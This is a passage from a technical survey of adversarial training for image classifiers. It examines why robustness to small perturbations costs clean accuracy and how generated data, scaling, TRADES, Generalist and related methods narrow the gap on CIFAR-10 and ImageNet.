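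Tramèr and colleagues use an invented task to explain how a network can be this insensitive and still do well on its test set. The correct label is the sign of a feature $x_1$, which equals +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, $x_2$, equals +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general. But the dataset's collector removed unusual cases, and in the remaining data $x_2$ matches the label, say, 99% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of $x_1$ but not of $x_2$. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ therefore has 99% robust accuracy on the dataset while ignoring the feature that defines the label. MNIST has such features too. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well and is robust to changes of 0.4.

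If this account is complete, however, excessive invariance doesn't explain lost clean accuracy. The 99% scores on untouched digits show that a network can be far too stable without losing accuracy on natural test images. The experiments show that a large perturbation budget rewards wrong answers on altered images, which is a different problem.

There is less evidence from photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that makes an ImageNet cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 to CIFAR-10 images that reliably fooled people. Both are at least three times the usual limit for the dataset. However, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that some CIFAR-100 attacks within 8/255 also changed what people saw.

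### Budgets that vary by image

If one budget is too large for some images and too small for others, each image could have its own. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate why this might be needed with four points in a plane. Two points of opposite classes are on the left, at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and another two are on the right, at heights 0.9 and 2. With a budget above 0.1, no classifier can protect both points on the left. With a budget of 0.1, a flat boundary at height 1 counts as perfectly robust, but it passes needlessly close to the lower point on the right. A boundary at 1.45 on that side would leave a margin of 0.55 to each point.

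Ideally, a classifier would keep its answer constant around each input for as far as the Bayes classifier does. Chowdhury and Urner admit that nobody can compute this distance from data alone. They instead use a ball around each training example, with a radius that is a fixed fraction of the distance to the nearest example of another class. If the fraction is at most one half, balls with different labels never overlap. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, from the same year, has the related aim of making a classifier as robust as possible while keeping the Bayes classifier's accuracy, but it uses a differently shaped safe region around each input.

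The nearest-example rule does not suit photographs, because the pixel distance from one photograph to another is a poor measure of how small a change can alter the content. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 54 steps apart, so a budget of half the distance to the nearest image with a different label would be at least 27 steps for every image. That is more than three times the usual 8 and above the 25 that fooled people.

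Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, therefore take the direction of a change into account as well as its size. They compare a change δ to image $x$ with the directions from $x$ towards stored training images $\tilde x$ of other classes:

$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max\big(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\,0\big)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x - x\|_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde x - x}{\|\tilde x - x\|_2}$$

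The term $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is how far δ moves the image in direction $u$. Moving the image halfway to a stored image of another class gives a value of at least 1. Even strong random noise hardly moves the image towards any particular photograph, so its value stays low. In an idealised version of the definition that uses the true classes, the true labeller is perfectly robust at a threshold of 1, so the definition creates no conflict with accuracy.

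The team applied 150 common corruptions, such as blur, fog and compression, to 5,000 ImageNet images. Many had ℓ∞ norms as large as the difference between two images of different classes, so any ℓ∞ limit large enough to include them would also include changes of class. The new measure distinguished most of the corruptions from changes of class. However, it relies on at most 50 stored images per class, so it could still count a change as safe if the change turned the object into something else that didn't resemble any stored image.

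### The case for keeping a fixed budget

The ℓ∞ ball is easy to compute and the same for every dataset, and attacks can search it efficiently. It also lets separate research groups compare their models. Jacobsen and colleagues criticize norms in their 2019 paper but still call robustness within a norm a useful benchmark. A definition based on human judgement would require people to label every altered image an attack might try.

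A better distance is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images. Anyone who had such a distance could label every image by comparing it with one example per class. Researchers have trained networks to imitate people's judgements of similarity, but Muthukumar and colleagues point out that attackers can fool those networks too.

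A looser definition of robustness may also hide a model's weakness. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which sets a separate training budget for each image. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, MMA has 85.50% clean accuracy and 37.20% accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard budget, compared with 83.50% and 49.89% for ordinary adversarial training with averaged weights. MMA's clean accuracy is two points higher, but its robust accuracy is almost 13 points lower, which can be seen only by giving both models the same test.

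Defenders of a new definition can reply that a fixed ball is sensible for testing but poor as a training target. Most recent proposals treat it this way. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from a budget of 8/255 and adjusts it for each image according to the network's confidence on that image relative to others. It also softens the training labels so that the network need not be fully certain about every altered image.

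Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest experiment on where a smaller budget is harmless. They selected CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly but could be made to misclassify with a change of only 0.8 steps. Cutting the training budget for these images from 8 steps to 0.8 barely affected the network's robustness and improved its clean accuracy. Cutting it for the other images removed much of the robustness. So at least part of the usual requirement that predictions stay constant near the boundary does not make the network more robust.

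Their full method uses the smaller budgets and also lets the network's internal response change steadily as the perturbation grows, provided the label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% on natural images and from 46.74% to 47.94% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 2.0 points on natural images and 0.6 under AutoAttack. The test stayed the same, so an easier definition of robustness can't explain the improvement. But on CIFAR-10 the method recovers less than a tenth of the clean accuracy that a ResNet-18 loses to adversarial training.

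Some of the accuracy loss may also be avoidable under the usual definition of robustness. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives one-dimensional tasks in which several classifiers share the lowest possible robust error but differ in natural error. Choosing the most accurate of them would reduce the loss without reducing robustness.

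## Whether more data and larger models close the gap

The explanations lead to different predictions about scale. If the task forces a loss of clean accuracy, some gap should remain however large the network and its training set are. If the loss comes from having too few training examples, the gap should shrink towards zero as the data grow. If the loss comes from training methods, better training on the same images should recover accuracy. CIFAR-10 provides the longest record for testing these predictions.

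Early progress made networks more robust without making them more accurate on natural images. The adversarially trained network that Schmidt and colleagues described in 2018 scored about 87% on natural images. The best network of 2020 trained without extra images, a WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal, Qin and colleagues, scored 85.29%. Under AutoAttack it scored 57.14%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Accuracy on natural images began to rise once teams added training images.

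### Generated training images

Robust self-training took its extra images from Tiny Images, a collection that is no longer available because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used computer-generated images instead:

1. Train a standard classifier and an image generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Draw new images from the generator and label them with the standard classifier.
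3. Adversarially train a new network on a mixture of original and generated images.

Their best generator was a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps.

Crops and flips of the original images help robust training less because they stay close to the originals. Gowal and colleagues argued that the extra images need to be varied and to complement the originals, and that realism matters less. They fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of each class and drew a million extremely blurry samples from these distributions. Training with one such sample for every four real images still raised a WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

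In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model that generates images of a requested class, so the images needed no separate labelling. The table compares these results with the 2020 network and the 2024 record, described below. The gap is measured from the 96.00% accuracy of a standard WideResNet-28-10.

| Year | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gap | Natural errors relative to standard |
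|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% | −10.7 | 3.7 times |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% | −7.3 | 2.8 times |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | −2.8 | 1.7 times |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | −2.3 | 1.6 times |

The first three networks have the same design, so size does not explain the improvement between them. The ratio of errors fell along with the gap, which addresses the earlier concern that percentage points alone might exaggerate the trend. The standard baseline, however, was trained without the generated images. If they raised its accuracy by 1.2 points, as real unlabelled images did for Raghunathan and colleagues, the 2023 gap would be about 4 points, still well below 10.7.

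CIFAR-100 shows the same trend. With 50 million generated images, the WideResNet-70-16's gap to the standard WideResNet-28-10 fell from 19.9 points to 5.5.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the task makes most of the accuracy loss unavoidable, but they do not clearly distinguish between the other two explanations. Both CIFAR-10 generators learned only from the original 50,000 images, so the generated images contain no information from new photographs. The original images must have held enough information to train a robust network with 93% clean accuracy, but earlier training failed to extract it. This failure could equally be described as a shortage of examples or a weakness of the training method.

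Generated training images can help more when the generator was trained on extra data. Zekai Wang and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, clean accuracy reached 65.19%, and robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 31.30%. Part of that gain may be unfair, because ImageNet contains TinyImageNet and the generator may have been trained on some of the test images.

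### Amount of data, length of training and size

Larger datasets usually come with longer training and larger networks. Zekai Wang and colleagues studied the effects of these three factors separately on CIFAR-10. They first varied the number of generated images while keeping the network (WideResNet-28-10) and the number of training steps fixed. The clean accuracy figures are the highest reached during training.

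| Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

The first million generated images added 6.6 points of clean accuracy, and the next 49 million added 0.1. Generated images also stopped the network from overfitting. Without them, its robust accuracy fell 9 points from its peak by the end of training, but with half a million it did not fall.

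Longer training helped only when there were enough images. With 20 million generated images, training six times as long raised clean accuracy from 91.27% to 92.58% and robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, doubling the training time lowered both. Increasing the network's size improved clean accuracy less than longer training did. With a million generated images and equal training, the smaller network scored 91.12% clean and 63.35% robust, while the WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights, scored 91.98% and 65.54%. Five repeat runs of the smaller network varied by only about 0.15 points, so random variation doesn't explain these differences.

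More data improved the best achievable combinations of clean and robust accuracy, but at a fixed amount of data there is still a trade-off between them. With a million generated images, lowering the weight that TRADES puts on stability from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.0 point.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this progress could go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images had seven levels of quality, measured by FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, which is zero when they match. They completed 238 training runs, most of which used each generated image about once.

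They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

For images with an FID of zero, the fit gave $A = 6.69$, $\alpha = 0.24$, $B = 9.89$, $\beta = 0.23$ and $E = 0.48$. Doubling the network size cuts the first term by about 15%, and doubling the data cuts the second by about 15%. The floor $E$ remains no matter how large the network and dataset become. With poorer images, the floor rises to $E\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$ and $B$ also changes.

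To turn losses into robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line through their results:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

At the floor of 0.48, this gives 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%. The best generator in the study had an FID of 1.65, which raises the floor to 0.56 and lowers the plateau to about 84%.

Getting close to 90% robust accuracy would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. By the formula, that much computation would be best used to train a network with a few trillion weights on tens of trillions of perfect images. The team's best model used about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, some 700 million times fewer. With images of the quality they had, 7,000 times their largest compute budget would raise robust accuracy only to about 80%.

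The formula works well within the range it was fitted to. It predicted the losses for two levels of image quality that the team had left out of the fit. It also indicated that the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the original, which had 267 million weights. Their clean accuracies were similar, at 93.11% and 93.25%.

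The plateau is much less certain, because estimating it requires extending the curve from about 74% robust accuracy to 90%. A second formula fitted to the same experiments has a floor of 0.52, which converts to about 87%. The floor could even come from the labels. Training used softened labels, which typically assign 91% to the correct class and 1% to each of the other nine. Even a perfect classifier has a cross-entropy of 0.50 against such labels, so if the test loss used them too, a fitted floor of 0.48 would not be evidence of a limit on accuracy.

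### People's answers on the attacked images

The team looked for independent evidence of a limit by testing people. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, marking their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the attacked images.

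Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, one altered image of a horse looked like a different animal.

Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, but the agreement is limited evidence because there were only three raters, all from one team, and nobody tested them on the 7,371 images. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the figure doesn't measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool them.

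Some of the human errors probably have nothing to do with the attack, because many of the images that fool the network are hard for people even before they are altered. The raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also mislabelled some 300 to 400 of the 2,629 originals, enough to account for roughly a third or more of their errors.

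Yang and colleagues took the distances between CIFAR-10 images as evidence that a budget of 8/255 is safe, but in the study, attacks on a strong robust network made about 7% of the test images invalid within that budget. The weaker attack used in training can also produce such images. When the team applied it to a test image of a horse, the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. If the same happens to training images, the network has to learn them under labels that no longer fit. This partly supports the view that the definition of robustness causes some of the loss in clean accuracy, although nobody has measured how much such examples reduce it.

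### What this implies for clean accuracy

The scaling law predicts robust accuracy but not the clean-accuracy gap. It is fitted to the TRADES loss, which adds the ordinary loss on natural images to five times a penalty for predictions that change under attack, and it does not separate the two parts. Since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, a plateau at 90% implies only that clean accuracy would be at least 90%, a level the best model had already passed.

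Clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy by 8.2 from the WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million generated images to the WideResNet-94-16. If that ratio held up to 90% robust accuracy, clean accuracy would be about 97%. At the lower ratio between the 2023 and 2024 robustness records, it would be about 96%. Either would match today's standard WideResNets but remain below the clean accuracy record of 99.50%. These rough estimates extrapolate linearly far beyond the data, and a standard network with the same resources would improve too. They do suggest that closing the last two or three points of the gap by scaling this design would take extremely large amounts of data and compute.

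Changing the architecture has improved accuracy with a smaller model and far less data. The WideResNet-94-16 is no longer the leading CIFAR-10 model. MeanSparse appeared to improve on it until a stronger attack removed the gain. In 2025, Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy with fewer weights than the WideResNet-94-16 and 50 million generated images instead of 300 million. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling law only to WideResNets, so its constants may not apply to transformers.

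The ViT-L/2 also shows that reaching its level of robustness on CIFAR-10 requires losing at most 4.2 points of clean accuracy, even if a classifier with 100% clean accuracy exists. The necessary loss could be larger at higher levels of robustness, where it has not yet been tested.

### Training recipes and network designs on ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.28 million real training images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) kept these images fixed and changed the training in stages. They used two small modern networks, ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network) and ViT-S (a transformer). Each row in the table adds one change to the row above it.

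| Training | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, robust | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 64.2% | 37.6% | 62.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from a trained standard network | 69.1% | 42.2% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavy data augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

Together, the three changes added 8.5 points of clean accuracy to one network and 9.7 to the other, without any new photographs. So a large part of the lost accuracy in the basic setup came from poor training. Training started from a standard network that had learned only from ImageNet, and starting from one trained on a much larger collection gave no further benefit. The three changes depend on each other. Heavy augmentation, which mixes and distorts the training images, made ConvNeXt training fail when it started from random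 weights, and it helped the ViT only with longer training.

Both networks in the table have a modified first stage. A normal ViT cuts the image into separate square patches, while the modified version uses several layers of small overlapping filters. With the full recipe, this change raised the ViT-S's accuracy from 69.2% to 72.5% on natural images and from 44.0% to 48.1% under attack. ConvNeXt-T gained less than a percentage point on either measure.

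Larger networks also improved both clean and robust accuracy. With 50 epochs of training, moving from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, which has three times as many weights, raised clean accuracy from 69.1% to 75.3% and robust accuracy from 47.5% to 54.4%. Training the larger network for 250 epochs added 0.6 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points of robust accuracy. Using a stronger attack in training then raised robust accuracy by another 0.1 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.7.

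ARES, a robustness benchmark by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), compares more designs. Its results for the four networks that Reznik and colleagues rechecked range from 71.0% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy for a ResNet-101 to 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy for a Swin-L. That difference has several causes, because the Swin-L has more than four times as many weights and was trained for longer with stronger augmentation.

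The base and large versions of the same designs give a fairer comparison. Zeyu Wang and colleagues, who trained the billion-weight ViT-g/14, list both with the same data and number of training images:

| Design | Base, clean | Base, robust | Large, clean | Large, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 76.0% | 55.8% | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Swin | 76.2% | 56.2% | 78.9% | 59.6% |

Roughly doubling the number of weights adds 2.0 to 2.7 points of clean accuracy. The two designs differ by less than a point at either size. Standard networks also improve with size, so only part of this gain narrows the gap.

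### Training on web images

Adversarial training on a billion images would normally require far too much computation. Zeyu Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by training first on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. Most web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each image to a numerical summary of its caption produced by a pretrained text network.

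The experiments increased the network size, the amount of data and the length of training in turn. In the table, robust accuracy means accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and the third column gives the number of images processed in the first stage, including repeats.

| Network | Images beyond ImageNet | Images processed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
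| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | LAION, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Each of the first three steps changes only one factor. A larger network added 1.8 points of clean accuracy, more varied images added 1.0 with no extra training, and longer training added 1.4. The largest improvements are in the last two rows, where several factors change at once, including the use of captions.

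Increasing model size helped more when combined with more data and longer training. The ViT-H was only 0.2 points more robust than the ViT-L with ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points more robust with ImageNet-21K and longer training. The ranking of designs also depended on the data. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B in both natural accuracy and robustness with ImageNet alone, but after training on LAION, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 2.6 points on natural images and 3.7 under attack.

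After a final training stage on larger images, the ViT-H reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 69.8% under AutoAttack. The ViT-g/14, a larger network trained on the same data, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was no higher. These models are still ahead of the public leaderboard, as the highest clean accuracy on ImageNet among the RobustBench models that Bunzel analysed in July 2026 was 81.48%.

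The gap to the best standard model, CoCa, was 12.1 points for the Swin-L and fell to 7.1 with training on the web images. CoCa also learned from very large collections of images and text, so a lack of images is a less convincing explanation for the remaining gap than it was for networks trained only on ImageNet. The models still differ in design and training method. A standard ViT-g/14 trained on the same images and captions would show how much of the 7.1 points is due to adversarial training.

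## Whether better training methods improve both accuracies

Most research teams cannot afford the largest adversarial training runs, so many keep the images and the network fixed and change only the training method. Some of these methods improve both natural and adversarial accuracy, while others raise one and lower the other.

Most training methods have a setting that can be adjusted to favour clean or robust accuracy, so each produces a curve of possible results. Moving along the curve raises one accuracy and lowers the other. A better method shifts the whole curve, giving more robustness at the same clean accuracy or more clean accuracy at the same robustness. To tell a better method from a different setting, a comparison has to hold one accuracy fixed. The usual reference curve comes from TRADES, the 2019 method by Zhang and colleagues.

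### How TRADES follows from the two kinds of error

Zhang and colleagues started from the split of robust error into natural error and boundary error. Training can't minimise either directly, because both count mistakes, and a count usually stays the same when the weights change slightly. They therefore replaced each count with a smooth quantity that training can lower. The derivation for two labels, where $f(x)$ is the classifier's score, has three steps.

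1. For natural error, they use a loss $\varphi(f(X)Y)$ that is small when the score has the correct sign and large when it does not. One choice is $\varphi(a)=\log_2(1+e^{-a})$, which equals 1 at $a=0$ and falls towards 0 as $a$ grows. Over all possible classifiers, minimising the average of this loss also minimises natural error.
2. An input adds to the boundary error only if some permitted $X'$ gives $f(X)f(X')\le 0$. Dividing by a positive number λ doesn't change the sign, so $\varphi(f(X)f(X')/\lambda)$ is then at least 1. For every other input it is at least 0. Therefore
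$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{X'}\varphi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$
3. Adding the two parts gives the training target:
$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\varphi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{X'}\varphi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

For more than two labels, they use cross-entropy and turn λ into a weight β = 1/λ in front of the second term:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

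The left term rewards correct predictions on natural images, and the right term penalises any difference between the predictions for the natural and attacked versions of an image, whatever the label. Plain adversarial training has only one term, which compares the prediction for the attacked image with the label. The penalty is lowest when $x'$ equals $x$, so its gradient there is zero, and the program adds a little random noise to give the inner search a direction.

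Zhang and colleagues proved that their bound on robust error is as tight as possible for some data distributions. But the practical version omits one function from the bound and uses λ to compensate, so the theory doesn't determine the best β. In the striped interval described earlier, a β near zero gives the classifier that follows every stripe, and a very large β gives the one that always returns the same answer.

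### Results at different weights

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β. The table shows seven of them, with robust accuracy measured against a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 117.84 |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 127.27 |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 129.41 |
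| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 131.69 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 133.44 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 133.49 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 132.36 |

The robust accuracy gained for each point of clean accuracy lost depends heavily on β. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of robust accuracy and removes 1.8 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1.0 point and removes 2.1. Every row uses TRADES, yet the sum of the two accuracies varies by almost 16 points. A new method with a higher sum than TRADES at one β may therefore be no better than TRADES at another.

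TRADES improves on plain adversarial training in some comparisons. With β = 1, a WideResNet-34-10 scored 88.64% on natural images and 49.14% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. *Generalist* (Wang and Wang, 2023) later reported that TRADES with β = 1 raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-32-10 under AutoAttack by 3.7 points over plain adversarial training, with almost the same clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18, the same setting raised clean accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.1 points.

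### Separate learners merged into one network

TRADES trains one network on two goals at once, so both goals have to share a learning rate and every other training setting. Generalist, the method that Wang and Wang introduced, gives each goal its own copy of the network:

1. One copy trains on natural images, and the other trains on ten-step PGD attacks.
2. After each training step, the program moves the weights of a third, global copy slightly towards a weighted average of the other two.
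3. From epoch 75 onwards, both learners restart from the global copy's weights every five epochs. This keeps their weights close enough for the average to remain a working network.
4. The robust learner has all the weight in the average until epoch 80. Its share then falls steadily to zero by epoch 120, while the natural learner's share rises.
5. The program keeps only the global copy, which is the same size as an ordinary network.

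With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Generalist scored 89.09% on natural images (clean accuracy) and 46.07% under AutoAttack (robust accuracy). TRADES with β = 6 scored 83.91% and 48.20%. These results could reflect only a trade-off, since Generalist's clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher and its robust accuracy 2.1 points lower. Wang and Wang therefore tuned TRADES for a clean accuracy of about 89%, and its robust accuracy fell to about 30%.

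The 30% comes from APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack includes, not from the full AutoAttack. TRADES would score the same or lower under the full AutoAttack, so this mismatch doesn't exaggerate Generalist's lead. Under APGD, Generalist scored 46.12%.

Another mismatch does exaggerate the lead. The tuned TRADES network had 89.91% clean accuracy, 0.8 points more than Generalist, and in this range TRADES's robust accuracy falls quickly as its clean accuracy rises. Linear interpolation between β = 0.2 and β = 0.4 in the table above gives TRADES about 38.8% robust accuracy at Generalist's clean accuracy. Generalist scored 50.0% under 20 steps of PGD, so its lead is closer to 11 points than 16. This estimate combines two teams' experiments, but small differences in training can't explain a lead that large.

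With a lower learning rate for its natural learner, Generalist was almost as robust as TRADES with β = 6 and 4.5 points more accurate on natural images. It scored 88.4% on natural images and 48.03% under AutoAttack. Training took 397 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 414 for TRADES, because training the natural learner adds little to the time spent generating attacks.

The larger WideResNet-32-10 reached 91.03% clean accuracy and 52.91% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 2.27 points below that of Wang and Wang's standard network, which scored 93.30%. But Zhang and colleagues trained a standard WideResNet of nearly the same design to 95.29%, which would make the gap 4.3 points. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained with Generalist had clean accuracy 2.9 points higher than one trained with plain adversarial training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only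 0.1 point higher.

Wang and Wang also proved that the global copy's error falls as the two learners improve. The proof assumes a convex loss, which has a single valley, but the loss of a deep network has many, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) extended the method to ImageNet in *Generalist++*. They used three-step attacks in training, a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 5,000 test images.

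| Network | Clean, plain | AutoAttack, plain | Clean, Generalist | AutoAttack, Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 65.48% | 35.88% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 68.92% | 39.60% |

Both accuracies rose for both networks, but by no more than 1.5 points. The team also doubled the training epochs for ImageNet, so some of the gain may come from longer training unless the baselines trained for equally long. Singh and colleagues found that longer training raised both accuracies. Their small ConvNeXt-T also beat both Generalist networks on both measures, so Generalist has not yet been shown to improve a strong ImageNet model.

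### Gentler treatment of images near the boundary

Plain adversarial training attacks every image with the full budget, including images that the network barely classifies correctly. Friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, stops the search for an attack soon after the network first misclassifies the image, instead of continuing to look for the worst possible change. Images near the decision boundary need few steps, so they receive the mildest attacks. Stopping early also saves computation.

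Wang and Wang's tests under AutoAttack suggest that friendly training mostly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it scored 87.72% clean and 43.14% robust accuracy, compared with 84.32% and 44.37% for plain adversarial training. TRADES at β = 1 had similar clean accuracy (87.88%) but lower robust accuracy (40.32%). On CIFAR-100, friendly training gained only 1.6 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.9 points of robust accuracy.

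*Robust Alignment*, the April 2026 paper by Yanyun Wang and colleagues, applies the idea more selectively. As described earlier, it reduces the budget only for images very close to the boundary. It also adds a penalty, computed as follows:

1. Make two versions of a training image by random cropping, flipping or similar changes.
2. Attack each version separately, and blend the two attacked images in some proportion.
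3. Blend the network's predictions for the two unattacked versions in the same proportion.
4. Penalise the difference between this blended prediction and the network's prediction for the blended image.

The penalty encourages predictions to change smoothly between related images. It requires attacking two versions of each image, which roughly doubles the computation needed for the search.

The new method's gains are small but mostly apply to both accuracies. On CIFAR-10, it raised a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy from 87.49% to 87.54% on natural images and from 50.96% to 51.76% under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same network gained 1.5 points on natural images and 1.3 points in robustness. Compared with the new method, TRADES was 1.8 points more accurate on natural images in that dataset but 1.3 points less robust.

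Yanyun Wang and colleagues also calculate a percentage improvement for each test, using whichever of two variants of their method did better on it. But a method improves both accuracies only if a single network improves both. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the clean accuracy of 83.69% comes from one network and the best PGD accuracy of 54.87% comes from another, which has only 79.70% clean accuracy.

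Some researchers do the opposite and give more weight to images near the decision boundary. One such method, GAIRAT, has 78.70% clean accuracy and 37.70% AutoAttack accuracy in Yanyun Wang and colleagues' list for CIFAR-10. Plain adversarial training with averaged model weights is 4.8 points higher on clean accuracy and 12.2 points higher on AutoAttack accuracy.

### Conflicting gradients and batch normalisation

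Keeping predictions stable can also interfere directly with learning to classify. Waseda and colleagues studied a loss that combines the error on natural images, the error on attacked images, and the distance between the network's internal representations $z$ and $z'$ of the two versions of an image. Two training goals conflict when their gradients point in opposing directions, so a step that improves one worsens the other. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the distance penalty conflicted with the classification loss for over 40% of the network's weights.

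The team traced the conflict to one of the two ways the network can shrink the penalized distance between $z$ and $z'$. Moving $z'$ towards $z$ repairs the representation of the attacked image, but moving $z$ towards $z'$ damages that of the natural image. A stop-gradient operation treats $z$ as a constant, so the penalty can only move $z'$.

Batch normalisation layers caused a separate problem. They rescale a network's internal values using the average and spread of those values in the current batch of images. Natural and attacked images have different averages and spreads, so statistics computed from both together suit neither. Waseda and colleagues gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers during training and kept only the layers for attacked images at test time. The table shows the effect of each change on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Gradient similarity ranges from −1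 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

| Change to training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

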